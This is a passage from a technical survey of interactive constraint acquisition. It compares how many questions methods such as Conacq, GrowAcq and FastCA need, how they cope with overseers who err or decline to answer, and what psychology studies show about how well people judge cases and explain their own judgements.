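Bessiere and colleagues tested Conacq's two strategies for choosing questions on sets of 80 to more than 6,000 candidate constraints. One strategy searches for an example that violates a single undecided constraint. The other, called optimistic, searches for an example that violates half of the constraints that could explain why the overseer rejected an earlier one.

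The random problems have arbitrary constraints between pairs of variables. In the Schur problems, numbered balls go into three boxes, and three balls must not all share a box if two of their numbers add up to the third. On a Golomb ruler, no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart.

| Problem | Constraints in target | Questions on one undecided constraint (of which "yes") | Optimistic questions (of which "yes") |
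|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5 variables | 10 | 20 (3) | 68 (3) |
| Schur, 6 balls | 6 | 53 (30) | 37 (19) |
| Schur, 10 balls | 20 | 342 (57) | 263 (48) |
| Golomb ruler, 4 marks | 18 | 95 (3) | 108 (2) |
| Golomb ruler, 6 marks | 110 | 337 (1) | 370 (1) |
| Golomb ruler, 8 marks | 385 | 993 (1) | 1,030 (1) |
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 56 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

Five variables form only ten pairs, so the random problem's ten constraints make it very dense. A case that violates several undecided constraints will therefore almost certainly break a real one. The simulated overseer refused 65 of the 68 optimistic questions, and each refusal could leave the learner with several possible explanations.

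A Schur constraint is much weaker, since it forbids only 3 of the 27 ways to place three balls. The overseer therefore accepts more often, and each acceptance can rule out several constraints at once. With ten balls, the optimistic strategy needed 23% fewer questions than the other one, even though the overseer accepted only 18% of its questions. So the better strategy depends on how much the overseer forbids, which the learner doesn't know at the start.

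On the six-mark Golomb ruler, the overseer answered "no" to 336 of the 337 questions. A "no" never rules out a constraint, so the strictest surviving candidate can change only when the overseer accepts a case. That candidate must therefore have been correct from the single acceptance onwards. The "no" answers only eliminated looser candidates, which the learner needed in order to establish that it was finished. They would not have let an assistant do anything more if it does only what every surviving candidate allows.

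Bessiere and colleagues also gave Conacq logical rules about how constraints imply one another. The rules hardly changed the number of questions it asked but cut the average time per question for the eight-mark ruler from 11 seconds to 3. Even with these rules, Conacq could not learn 4×4 Sudoku in 1,000 questions.

### Random examples instead of questions

For comparison, Bessiere and colleagues gave a passive version of Conacq 100 randomly generated examples with correct verdicts. On Sudoku and the larger Golomb rulers, practically all of them were unacceptable. Only about one in 15 million ways to fill a 4×4 Sudoku grid is valid (288 of roughly 4.3 billion). A random grid also breaks so many rules at once that its rejection gives almost no information about any one of them.

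A single acceptable example helped far more than 100 random ones. For the six-mark ruler, the strictest candidate accepted no rulers after 100 random examples. When the learner also had one valid ruler, the strictest candidate accepted exactly the valid rulers. One valid 4×4 Sudoku grid helped less, as the strictest candidate then accepted only 8% of the valid grids.

How many examples a learner saves by choosing its own questions depends on the problem. With the extra logical rules, the passive learner needed an average of 123 examples to converge on the Schur problem with eight balls and 323 with ten. The active learner, testing one undecided constraint at a time, needed 128 and 337 questions. Random placements of eight balls are acceptable about a third of the time, and they tend to violate several undecided constraints at once, so they work much like optimistic questions. But on the dense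 five-variable problem, the passive learner needed 818 examples and the active learner needed 21 questions.

### From complete cases to fragments

Partial queries made it possible to learn full 9×9 Sudoku, but only with thousands of questions. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) reports about 9,000 questions for QuAcq, 7,000 for MQuAcq and 5,000 for GrowAcq, a newer method. On a nurse-rostering problem with 105 shifts, the three methods needed about 11,000, 9,000 and 5,000. The paper's citation for QuAcq is the paper that introduced QuAcq2, so its QuAcq figures may be for either version.

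*Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* introduces GrowAcq, which starts with a few variables and adds the others one at a time, learning all the constraints on each new variable before adding the next. In the scheduling example, it would learn the rules for payments 1 and 2, then ask about the rules that relate payment 3 to them. The early questions are short, and after a refusal there are fewer variables to search.

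A second change lets the learner decide whether to test constraints one at a time or several together, based on how often each relation has turned out to be in the target. Suppose a quarter of the ≠ constraints settled so far were in the target. Testing the rest one by one should find the next one in the target after about four questions. If the learner violates many at once, the overseer will probably say no, and finding the constraint responsible takes roughly log2 n further questions, or about six for 81 variables. Testing one by one therefore takes fewer questions. If only one in fifty were in the target, violating many at once would be better. These are much the same two strategies as in the Conacq experiments, but the learner now uses the overseer's earlier answers to choose between them.

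The baseline in these experiments was MQuAcq-2, a version of MQuAcq that also exploits patterns among the constraints it has learned:

| Problem | MQuAcq-2 | GrowAcq | GrowAcq with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Sudoku (irregular boxes) | 6,458 | 5,863 | 3,963 |
| Murder (a logic puzzle) | 370 | 357 | 250 |
| Random, 100 variables | 5,708 | 4,804 | 4,820 |
| Golomb ruler, 8 marks, simplified | 233 | 270 | 100 |
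| Job-shop scheduling | 590 | 786 | 776 |

Guidance saved the most where one kind of constraint was common. Job-shop scheduling has few constraints for its size, so most new variables bring only candidates to strike out, and a learner that sees the whole problem can remove more of them with each acceptance. GrowAcq needed a third more questions there than MQuAcq-2. (The paper gives the increase as 25%, which is the difference as a share of the larger count.)

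The number of questions also depends on the solver that constructs them. With a specially modified solver, MQuAcq-2 learned jigsaw Sudoku in 5,042 questions, fewer than unguided GrowAcq needed with an ordinary solver. Unguided GrowAcq's advantage on this problem therefore depends on which solver MQuAcq-2 uses. Guided GrowAcq needed fewer questions than either, at 3,963.

### How long the overseer waits

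The gains in waiting time are much larger. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* includes a job-shop problem with about a million constraints in its bias. The longest wait for a question was more than five and a half hours with MQuAcq-2 and seven seconds with GrowAcq, which handles only the constraints on the newest variable at each stage. GrowAcq needed more questions, 10,309 compared with 8,012. It would still be the better choice if a person were answering, though few people would answer that many questions with either method.

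A learner can also keep the wait short by giving up on questions that are hard to construct, but it may then stop before it has finished learning, which is called premature convergence. Across 16 configurations of an earlier time-limited method for constructing questions, only 32% of runs on jigsaw Sudoku converged. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* replaces that method with one that makes the solver's problem easier by leaving out variables that no longer appear in any undecided constraint. The new method converged in every run, and its longest wait was under five seconds. Question counts are comparable only between runs that converged, because a learner that gives up early asks fewer questions but doesn't finish learning.

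### Learning which constraints to expect

Counting relations misses most of the pattern in a problem like Sudoku. A ≠ constraint between two cells in the same row is always real, while one between two cells chosen at random usually isn't. In *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) therefore train a classifier during the dialogue. Each constraint the learner adopts or strikes out becomes a training example, described by its relation and by features of its variables, such as whether they are in the same row. The classifier estimates how likely each undecided constraint is to be real, and the learner uses those estimates to choose its questions.

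The best of four classifiers was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It made useful predictions early, when few constraints had been settled. Using it to choose the main questions reduced their total number on every problem except a random one included as a control, by an average of 52% compared with unguided GrowAcq. Compared with counting relations, the average reduction was 32%. Also guiding the follow-up questions after a refusal gave a further 10% reduction on average, and the largest total reduction was 72%. The longest wait was under two seconds.

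On the random problem, the classifier had no pattern to find and saved nothing. The savings on the other problems partly reflect information that somebody supplied before the dialogue. For Sudoku, the learner received the variables as a 9×9 table, so it could tell which cells shared a row. A manager's unstated rules about payments may also have a pattern, but the classifier can detect it only if the description of each payment includes whatever the pattern depends on.

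Even with these improvements, the dialogues are long. If a person took ten seconds per answer, the 3,963 questions for jigsaw Sudoku would take 11 hours. That may be worthwhile for a network that someone will use for years. Bessiere and colleagues point out that a solver can apply the learned rules of Sudoku to any grid of the same size. But they concede that even Conacq's much smaller question counts are too large for a human user.

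### Drafting the rules from a few examples

A hybrid method starts from cases the overseer has already accepted, such as past timetables. It drafts every rule that fits them all, then asks questions to remove rules that fit only by coincidence.

Such coincidences are common when there are few examples. In the scheduling problem, the manager's only rule was that payroll and rent must go out in different weeks. Suppose the learner sees five schedules drawn at random from those she would accept. Each of the other five pairs of payments has a 3/4 chance of being in different weeks in any one schedule, and so a 24% chance of being in different weeks in all five. The learner would therefore draft an average of 1.2 false ≠ constraints, compared with 0.3 if it saw ten schedules.

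Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, apply this approach to rules that cover many variables at once, such as "all these cells are different" or "at most two of these nurses work at the weekend". Their method has three phases:

1. It drafts rules from five acceptable examples, using a library of common rule types.
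2. It tests each draft with cases that violate it. An acceptance counts against the draft and a refusal counts for it. A classifier trained beforehand supplies the starting probability, and the learner adopts the draft at 90% and rejects it at 10%.
3. It runs MQuAcq-2 to settle the remaining constraints on pairs of variables.

A rejected draft rule may be nearly right. Suppose that at most two of four nurses work at the weekend in all five rosters, but the real rule applies to only three of them. The overseer will then accept a roster in which the fourth nurse works alongside two of the others. This roster breaks the draft, so the learner rejects the draft and tries the same rule again with one nurse left out. The learner recovered 22 rules this way on the nurse-rostering problem.

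To measure the benefit of the second phase, Balafas and colleagues ran the method with and without it. They then took 100 acceptable cases from each target and checked how many the learned rules allowed:

| Problem | Rules drafted | Questions without phase 2 | Acceptable cases allowed | Questions with phase 2 | Acceptable cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 49 | 450 | 82% | 808 | 100% |
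| Champions League groups | 27 | 61 | 71% | 251 | 100% |
| Exam timetable | 46 | 124 | 64% | 172 | 100% |
| Virtual machines | 118 | 145 | 39% | 351 | 100% |
| Nurse roster | 68 | 189 | 33% | 275 | 100% |

Without the second phase, the learned rules were far too strict, and a hospital using them would have rejected two of every three workable rosters. The rules learned with the full method allowed every acceptable case in the samples. This is strong evidence that they are not too strict, but not proof, because a rule that wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable cases would still allow all of 100 randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time.

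The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives different ones for the same five-example setting. It lists 858 questions for Sudoku instead of 808, and 423 for the nurse roster instead of 275. It also shows that, without the second phase, the learned rules allow 26% of acceptable Champions League groupings instead of 71%. Both tables show the same overall result.

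More examples shorten the dialogue. With 50 acceptable rosters instead of five, the number of questions for nurse rostering fell from 423 to 75. A real hospital's records might help less, because habits make rosters resemble one another. If the same nurse has always worked on Mondays, 50 rosters show no more than five would about whether she has to.

Balafas and colleagues compare their 808 questions for Sudoku with 6,672 in earlier work that used MQuAcq-2 from scratch. The library of rule types probably accounts for much of the difference. Sudoku consists of 27 "all different" rules, one for each row, column and box, but a learner limited to rules about pairs of cells has to find 810 separate ≠ constraints. The hybrid method therefore works best when the designer has correctly guessed what kinds of rules the overseer follows.

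They also describe LLMAcq, in which the user explains a refusal in ordinary language and a language model extracts the violated constraint. This brings back the "no, because" answers of the first matchmaker programs. LLMAcq reportedly needs orders of magnitude fewer questions than QuAcq2, but the user must be able to explain the refusal.

### When a program is the judge

In some applications the overseer really is a program, such as the robot simulator mentioned earlier, and a long dialogue takes only computing time. The simulator contains no list of the conditions for success, but in 2008 Paulin, Bessiere and Sallantin used its verdicts to learn those conditions as a constraint network.

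PreCa, a system by Menguy, Bardin, Gotlieb and Lazaar, applies the same idea to software. Many functions work only if their inputs meet conditions called *preconditions*, which programmers often don't write down. For example, a function that copies text may crash if one of the memory addresses it receives is empty. The target constraint is the missing precondition. To find it, the learner chooses inputs, runs the function, and checks whether the result is correct. This check replaces the overseer's judgement.

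In maintenance planning for a power grid, a power-flow calculation can also act as the judge. When one line is out of service, others carry its load, so planners need to know which lines can be out at the same time. The calculation can check any particular set of outages, but its equations are nonlinear and hard to build into a scheduling program. A learner can instead run the calculation on example sets of outages and give the scheduler simple constraints such as "lines A and B must not be out in the same week".

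With a judge like this, asking more questions may be worthwhile if each is quicker to prepare. Belmecheri and colleagues designed FastCA on this principle. It goes through the bias one constraint at a time, showing a fragment that violates that constraint, without searching elaborately for a good question. On Sudoku it asked about 18,000 questions, compared with GrowAcq's 5,000, but spent only about 0.02 seconds on each.

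Even so, FastCA finished sooner than GrowAcq on only three of nine problems and tied on one. On Sudoku, FastCA took 395 seconds and GrowAcq took 166. A slower judge would widen the gap. At one second per answer, the answers alone would take five hours for FastCA and less than an hour and a half for GrowAcq. At least one of the paper's figures also seems to be wrong. Belmecheri and colleagues prove that FastCA never asks more questions than there are constraints in the bias, but they report 29,000 questions for a random problem with a bias of 12,250.

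The learner cannot use FastCA or QuAcq with many program judges, because these programs cannot judge fragments. A function won't run with half its inputs missing, and a simulator needs the whole sequence of movements. The learner then has to ask about complete cases, as Conacq does, and for some biases the number of questions can grow exponentially. With the power-flow calculation, the learner can still test each pair of lines separately, because a plan with two lines out and all the others in service is a complete case.

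A program's verdicts are also only as accurate as the program. If the robot simulator doesn't model slippery floors, the learned network won't account for them either. And since nobody knows the target in advance in these applications, it may lie outside the bias. But when a program can give verdicts quickly, the learner can use the random check that Angluin proposed as a substitute for equivalence queries. A rule that is wrong on at least one case in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of passing about 4,600 random cases. That is far more cases than a person would judge, but a program may get through them in a few minutes.

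## Experiments with simulated overseers who err or decline to answer

To test how an unreliable overseer affects learning, researchers change only the program that simulates the overseer in the usual experiment. The program still computes the correct answer, but at a set rate it reverses that answer or returns "I don't know" instead. The researchers then compare the learned rule with the target.

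Three things can go wrong. The dialogue may get longer and take more of the manager's time. The learned rule may be too strict, so that the assistant holds back payments she would approve, or too loose, so that it makes payments she would refuse. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a rule is too strict or too loose.

### When the overseer says "I don't know"

*Omissions in Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Stergiou and Bessière, 2020) gave MQuAcq-2 two ways to continue after an omission. In the first, the learner ignores the omission, stores the case to avoid repeating it, and constructs another question. This makes sense if omissions are random, because another case will usually settle the same constraint.

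The second method assumes that the overseer is unsure whether a particular constraint applies. To find that constraint, the learner removes variables until the answer changes from "I don't know" to "acceptable", much as QuAcq does to trace a refusal. The learner then puts the constraint on a separate list and avoids violating it in later questions.

Suppose the manager isn't sure whether payments 3 and 4 may share a week, but knows that payments 5 and 6 may not. In an example from Tsouros and colleagues, the learner shows her a schedule that puts payments 1 to 8 in weeks 1, 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, and she refuses it. It then shows only the first four payments, and she says she doesn't know. Payments 3 and 4 are the only two of these in the same week, so her doubt must be about them. The only other payments that share a week in the full schedule are 5 and 6, so that must be why she refused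 it.

The researchers tested ignoring omissions with an overseer who withheld 20% of her answers at random. They tested both methods with an overseer who was unsure about 15 to 22 particular constraints. She said "I don't know" whenever a case violated one of these but broke no rule she was sure of. The table shows the number of questions for each method with the kind of omission it suits:

| Problem | No omissions | Random omissions, ignored | Uncertain constraints, traced |
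|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 494 | 624 | 480 |
| Murder | 384 | 484 | 397 |
| Random, 50 variables | 1,031 | 1,464 | 1,095 |
| Radio frequencies | 1,157 | 1,391 | 1,273 |

Random omissions made the dialogue 20% to 42% longer, but the learner still found every constraint in three of the problems and an average of 60 out of 61 in Zebra. Each omission added roughly one question. Computing time rose more steeply, from 9 to 48 seconds for Zebra, because most of the extra questions were new cases that the solver had to construct.

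Tracing uncertain constraints added fewer questions. Tsouros and colleagues report an increase of at most 6.2%, although their own figures for the radio problem show 10%. The learner found at least 96% of the constraints that the overseer was sure about in every problem.

Ignoring omissions works badly when the overseer declines to answer because she is unsure about a constraint. The learner keeps constructing new cases that violate that constraint, and she keeps saying she doesn't know. There can be exponentially many such cases, so the method failed to finish within ten hours. Tsouros and colleagues therefore stopped it once omissions exceeded 30% of the questions. By then it had learned nearly everything the overseer was sure about in three problems, but only 23% in the radio problem, where the learned rule was far too loose.

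With tracing, the result also depends on how an assistant treats the uncertain constraints. In Zebra, 11 of the 16 were in the target, so leaving them all out would make the rule too loose. In the random problem, only one of the 15 was, so enforcing them all would add 14 unnecessary prohibitions. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by referring a case to the manager when the case breaks only uncertain constraints.

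### Records with wrong labels

The error-tolerant learners SeqAcq and BayesAcq work from past examples and don't ask questions. The scheduling problem, where payroll (payment 1) and rent (payment 4) must go out in different weeks, shows why an ordinary version space cannot tolerate errors. Suppose the firm has records of 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable schedules, but somebody has misfiled one unacceptable schedule, 1, 2, 3, 1, as accepted.

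Conacq.1, the passive version of Conacq, removes x1 ≠ x4 because the one mislabeled example in 2,000 was accepted despite violating it. No remaining constraint can then explain why the overseer refused schedules such as 2, 1, 3, 2, so the version space collapses and the learner is left with no rule.

*Robust Constraint Acquisition by Sequential Analysis* (Prestwich, 2020) describes SeqAcq, which judges each constraint separately. It draws examples at random and drops the constraint once it has rejected R examples that the overseer accepted. If the constraint first rejects A examples that the overseer also rejected, SeqAcq keeps it. With R set to 2, the single wrong label cannot remove x1 ≠ x4. A false constraint such as x1 ≠ x2 would reject about a quarter of the acceptable schedules and a quarter of the unacceptable ones, so it would soon reach R.

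Prestwich, Freuder and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier-based constraint acquisition*, present BayesAcq, which starts from a naive Bayes classifier. This is a simple statistical model that weighs each feature of an example separately to decide which class the example belongs to. Here the classes are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and each feature records whether the example violates a particular constraint. Once they have the weights, the researchers discard the classifier and keep the constraints with the largest ones. A constraint's weight is

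10 log10((refused examples it rejects + 0.01) / (accepted examples it rejects + 0.01)).

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. The usual threshold is 20, which corresponds to a ratio of 100 to 1. With correct records, x1 ≠ x4 scores 50. The wrong label lowers this to 30, still above the threshold, while x1 ≠ x2 scores about 0.

Prestwich tested SeqAcq on a 20×20 Latin square, a grid in which no number may repeat in a row or column. The target has 7,600 constraints, and the bias has 239,400. Prestwich reversed some of the labels and varied R:

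| Wrong labels | A | R | Constraints learned | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1 | 5,718 | too loose |
| 1% | 50 | 4 to 10 | 7,600 | exact |
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 7,756 | too strict |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 7,295 | too loose |
| 10% | 100 | 25 to 35 | 7,600 | exact |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 7,723 | too strict |

If R is low, a few wrong labels can remove a real constraint, and if it is high, false constraints can be accepted. The user can therefore choose which kind of error to risk. Prestwich could check which settings give the exact rule because the target was known, but a firm with only its records could not.

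Prestwich and colleagues proved that, in BayesAcq, enough correct examples can outweigh any fixed number of wrong ones. A constant error rate is harder to handle because more examples also bring more errors. They tested error rates of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20% on Sudoku and on a random logical formula with 250 variables. Some threshold recovered the target exactly at every rate up to 10%, but none did at 20%.

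The usual threshold of 20 already fails at 1%, where some of the formula's real constraints score only 18 and Sudoku needs a threshold between 2 and 6. Keeping the threshold at 20 would lose real constraints and make the rule too loose. At 10%, the only threshold that works for Sudoku is 2. The results show only whether exact recovery is possible, not how many constraints the learner loses or wrongly adds when recovery fails, so the best rule at 20% could be nearly right or useless.

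SeqAcq's early stopping relies on false constraints rejecting about as many accepted examples as refused ones. Prestwich found exceptions only among constraints that cover most or all of the variables. Prestwich and Wilson (2024), in *A statistical approach to learning constraints*, later acknowledged that their method's correctness depends on an assumption that doesn't always hold, but argued that the assumption is reasonable in practice.

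Payment limits are one case where the even split fails. Suppose the manager's limit is 9, and the records contain 100 payments at each level from 1 to 9 and 900 at higher levels. If every label is correct, the constraint "nothing above level 8" rejects 900 payments labelled refused and 100 labelled accepted, even though it is too strict. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the true constraint, "nothing above level 9", rejects 810 payments labelled refused and 90 labelled accepted, which is the same ratio. A learner that judges each constraint separately cannot tell these cases apart unless it knows the error rate.

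Both methods also need many accepted and many refused examples. SeqAcq's tests used at least a thousand examples, about half of them unacceptable. A firm's records may contain few refused schedules, because people tend to keep the schedules they used. SeqAcq learns few constraints when it has few refused examples, so the rule is too loose. If it has few accepted examples, it keeps constraints it should drop, and the rule is too strict.

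### Active learners and wrong answers

Tsouros and Stergiou pointed out that nobody had studied how wrong answers affect constraint acquisition algorithms. Even without such tests, a learner's design can show which way wrong answers would bias it.

The hybrid method of Balafas and colleagues keeps a probability for each drafted rule, but that probability drops to zero if the overseer accepts a single case that violates the draft, even by mistake. Each rejection of such a case multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, so a draft that starts at 60% needs six rejections to reach the 90% required for adoption.

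If the overseer wrongly accepted 10% of unacceptable cases, a true rule would pass all six tests only 53% of the time. A false rule that started at 60% would usually need six wrong refusals in a row to be adopted. The method is therefore well protected against adopting overly strict rules, but it easily discards true ones. Later steps may recover some of them.

Belmecheri and colleagues describe FastCA as "inherently robust" to wrong answers, whereas one mistake can make QuAcq's search for a violated constraint go wrong. In FastCA, a wrong answer affects only constraints on the variables in that question, and learning continues. This robustness means only that the dialogue finishes. FastCA usually asks about each constraint once, so later answers rarely correct a mistake.

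In Sudoku, 810 of the 3,240 pairs of cells have a real constraint and the other 2,430 have none. The bias contains six constraints for every pair. By a rough calculation, if 1% of answers were wrong, FastCA would lose about eight real constraints and could add about 140 false ones. The false constraints together would rule out practically every valid grid.

### A trained model as the judge

FastCA's intended overseer is a trained model. Belmecheri and colleagues built one called T-Oracle, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They trained it to classify cases in three ways:

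- The first version learned from 5,000 acceptable and 5,000 unacceptable complete cases.
- The second learned from 200 complete cases and 2,000 fragments, half of each acceptable.
- The third learned from fragments that each contained exactly the variables of one real constraint.

The researchers report precision and recall as well as accuracy, which distinguishes false prohibitions, which lower recall, from false permissions, which lower precision. The first version had perfect recall on every problem, so it made no false prohibitions in the tests. The second did worse on job-shop scheduling and Zebra. The third did well throughout, but preparing its training data required knowing which variables the real constraints connected. That information isn't available when nobody has written down the overseer's rules.

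T-Oracle's errors can also follow a pattern. Belmecheri and colleagues found that a judge trained mostly on ≠ constraints becomes biased towards that relation, so they balanced the training examples. Otherwise, the model could misjudge many cases involving a rarer relation, and asking it again would not help.

Language models can also interpret an overseer's words instead of judging cases, as in LLMAcq. If the model misinterprets those words, the learner could get a wrong constraint even when the overseer is right.

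*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) distinguishes replies that contradict a constraint the learner has already adopted from replies that reveal a missing one, as when a user who gets a film recommendation says "I wanted a comedy". If the system mistook the second kind for the first, the learner might drop a correct constraint.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

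Researchers have more directly tested how wrong answers affect learners of finite automata. An automaton reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it, so it can represent a rule about the order of events, such as "no payment before its invoice". *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) reports more than 18,000 distinct experiments on 36 models of real systems. Its learner repeats a query up to a set limit and then takes the majority answer, which helps only if the errors vary between repeats.

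*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) adds questions about which of two cases is better. In one experiment, the researchers reversed a growing share of the answers, which made it harder for the learner to gather the facts it needed. This result is relevant to how long the dialogue takes, but not to whether a wrong rule would be too strict or too loose.

Khmelnitsky (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, compared kinds of error on several hundred automata. L\* learns automata from membership and equivalence queries, but in these tests Angluin's random check replaced the equivalence queries. In some tests, the judge reversed its verdict on a sequence with a small probability, or changed some of the symbols before judging it. In others, its errors followed a fixed pattern.

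L* worked well with the random errors but poorly with the structured ones. Khmelnitsky measured success by whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the noisy judge was. This overall measure doesn't distinguish rules that are too strict from rules that are too loose.

Independent random errors are about the easiest kind to correct, because they are scattered across cases and the correct answers outweigh them. Suppose a firm has ten rules that each account for a tenth of the manager's refusals, and she forgets one of them. A tenth of her refusals then become acceptances, much like the 10% error rate in the SeqAcq test. But all the errors concern the same rule, so it looks like a false constraint in the records. No value of R would recover it without also admitting false constraints that look the same. Tests with random errors therefore overstate the error rate a learner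 can tolerate when a person's mistakes have a common cause.

### Whether the tests match a real use

Simonis (2026), in *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*, says that constraint acquisition from noisy data still has no clearly defined realistic use. Simonis's own tool assumes that every label is correct. The tests of SeqAcq and BayesAcq support this criticism, because they used puzzles and random formulas with roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable examples, and the researchers reversed labels at random instead of using a real overseer's mistakes.

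T-Oracle is closer to real use, since someone might well replace a slow overseer with a faster model that sometimes errs. Its mistakes also come from the model itself, so the researchers don't have to add them. But they generated its training examples from problems whose rules they already knew. A more realistic test would start with a firm's actual decisions and have someone rejudge the same cases more carefully. The second judgements would show how often the original decisions were wrong and whether the mistakes had a pattern.

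## Studies of human judges

Asking people to judge cases makes sense only if they judge cases better than they state rules. Psychologists have good evidence that people describe their own rules poorly, but less evidence that they judge cases well.

### What people can say about their own judgements

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know what influenced a judgement and, when asked, offer whatever reason seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

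Nisbett and Wilson report another study, which measured stated and real influences separately. Participants read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. When participants rated her intelligence, their account of what had swayed them correlated 0.94 with the real effects. For how much they liked her and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Other people, who had only heard the details summarised, guessed the effects about as well in each case. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the accurate accounts came from common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent rather than from participants observing their own thinking.

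Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics later objected to the statistics in the job study and argued that a reanalysis showed participants had some self-knowledge. Few researchers tried to build on the experiments. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but says that no research programme was continuing the work.

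The stocking study is also a problem for anyone who wants to learn from judgements. The shoppers' verdicts were wrong as well as their explanations, since the four pairs were identical and none could be the best. A learner that trusted those verdicts would have learned to prefer pairs at the right-hand end of the table.

Studies of experts come closer to the manager's situation. A researcher collects an expert's verdicts on many cases, uses statistics to work out how much weight she gave each piece of information, and compares those weights with the ones she says she used. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe this technique, called *judgement analysis* or policy capturing, as a way to bring out the consistent policy underlying inconsistent judgements. The researcher has the same aim as the learner, but chooses all the cases in advance and usually assumes that the policy is a weighted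 sum.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies, which were mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The review found serious discrepancies between stated and inferred weights in every study that allowed a comparison, but almost every study also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to training, since a stockbroker could state the textbook weights before evaluating any stocks. They wanted researchers to check whether an expert's account of her own weights predicts her judgements any better than her guess about a colleague's weights does. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, correlations between stated and inferred weights typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70.

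*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious recent challenge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for this kind of comparison, and the result suggests that the participants had some real self-knowledge.

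Morris and colleagues also explain why earlier studies may have made people look worse. Those studies assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but only 40% of the participants in the Morris study did. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute. In the terms of constraint acquisition, the earlier researchers' bias left out the rules most people were using, and the researchers attributed the mismatch to the people.

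About half of the participants choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, though the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. Participants also had a list of the attributes and had just made 100 choices, so they had far more help than someone asked to write a policy from scratch. The task was to report weights, and a manager may know that the size of a payment matters most without knowing that her limit is level 9.

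Farber (2026), a student thesis, seems to point the other way. Only 12.9% of its 471 participants gave their top ranking to the attribute that most influenced their food choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among the nine attributes. But Farber inferred each person's top attribute from just 27 choices, so some of the mismatches are probably inference errors.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) directly compared judging cases with stating rules. The researchers asked 37 non-programmers to each build three filters for YouTube comments they didn't want to see. Each person built one by labelling examples, one by writing rules and one by describing their wishes to a language model, with 15 minutes for each. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments that its builder had labelled beforehand.

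The written descriptions were generally the fastest method and produced the best filters, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Participants still found labelling easiest when their preferences were "ill-defined but intuitive", the situation constraint acquisition is meant for. They preferred rules for blocking particular topics, and descriptions when they knew in general terms what they wanted.

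So stating a preference loosely can work better than judging examples, at least when the system interpreting it has already learned what people usually mean by "insulting". The language model had learned this before the task, while the filter trained on examples had only 15 minutes of labels to learn from. Participants had also judged 100 comments before writing anything, which may have helped them describe their preferences. Even so, the descriptions often stopped improving within five minutes, and participants then added examples that the filter had got wrong.

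### Questions nobody can answer

In the early 1990s, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang studied what can happen when a person judges the cases that a halving search produces.

Baum and Lang had first tested their method on simulated targets. The learner had to reproduce a hidden neural network's classifications, and a program answered its questions. They report that on the larger problems, asking questions worked much better than ordinary training without questions, which fitted only 90% of the examples after 150 hours of computing time.

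They then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering, and described the result in a 1992 paper, *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*. To locate the border between fives and sevens, the learner constructed images partway between a 5 and a 7. These typically looked like random blurs. People could not classify them reliably, and the attempt failed.

The same kind of search causes no problems on the payment chain, because any amount between two payments is also a possible payment. But an image halfway between two digits may not be a digit, so the correct answer to many of the questions was "neither", which the learner could not use.

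Even a natural case can be hard to judge if it is close to the border. The learner asks about cases on which the remaining candidates disagree, and the overseer often has little basis for judging those cases either. A question that divides the candidates evenly may therefore provide less information than one that divides them unevenly. Suppose there are sixteen candidates, and one question splits them eight and eight, but the overseer answers it correctly only 60% of the time. By the entropy formula used earlier for noisy answers, her answer provides about 0.03 bits. A question that splits them two and fourteen, and that she always answers correctly, provides about 0.54 bits. The even split is the better question only if she would answer it correctly more than about 90% of the time.

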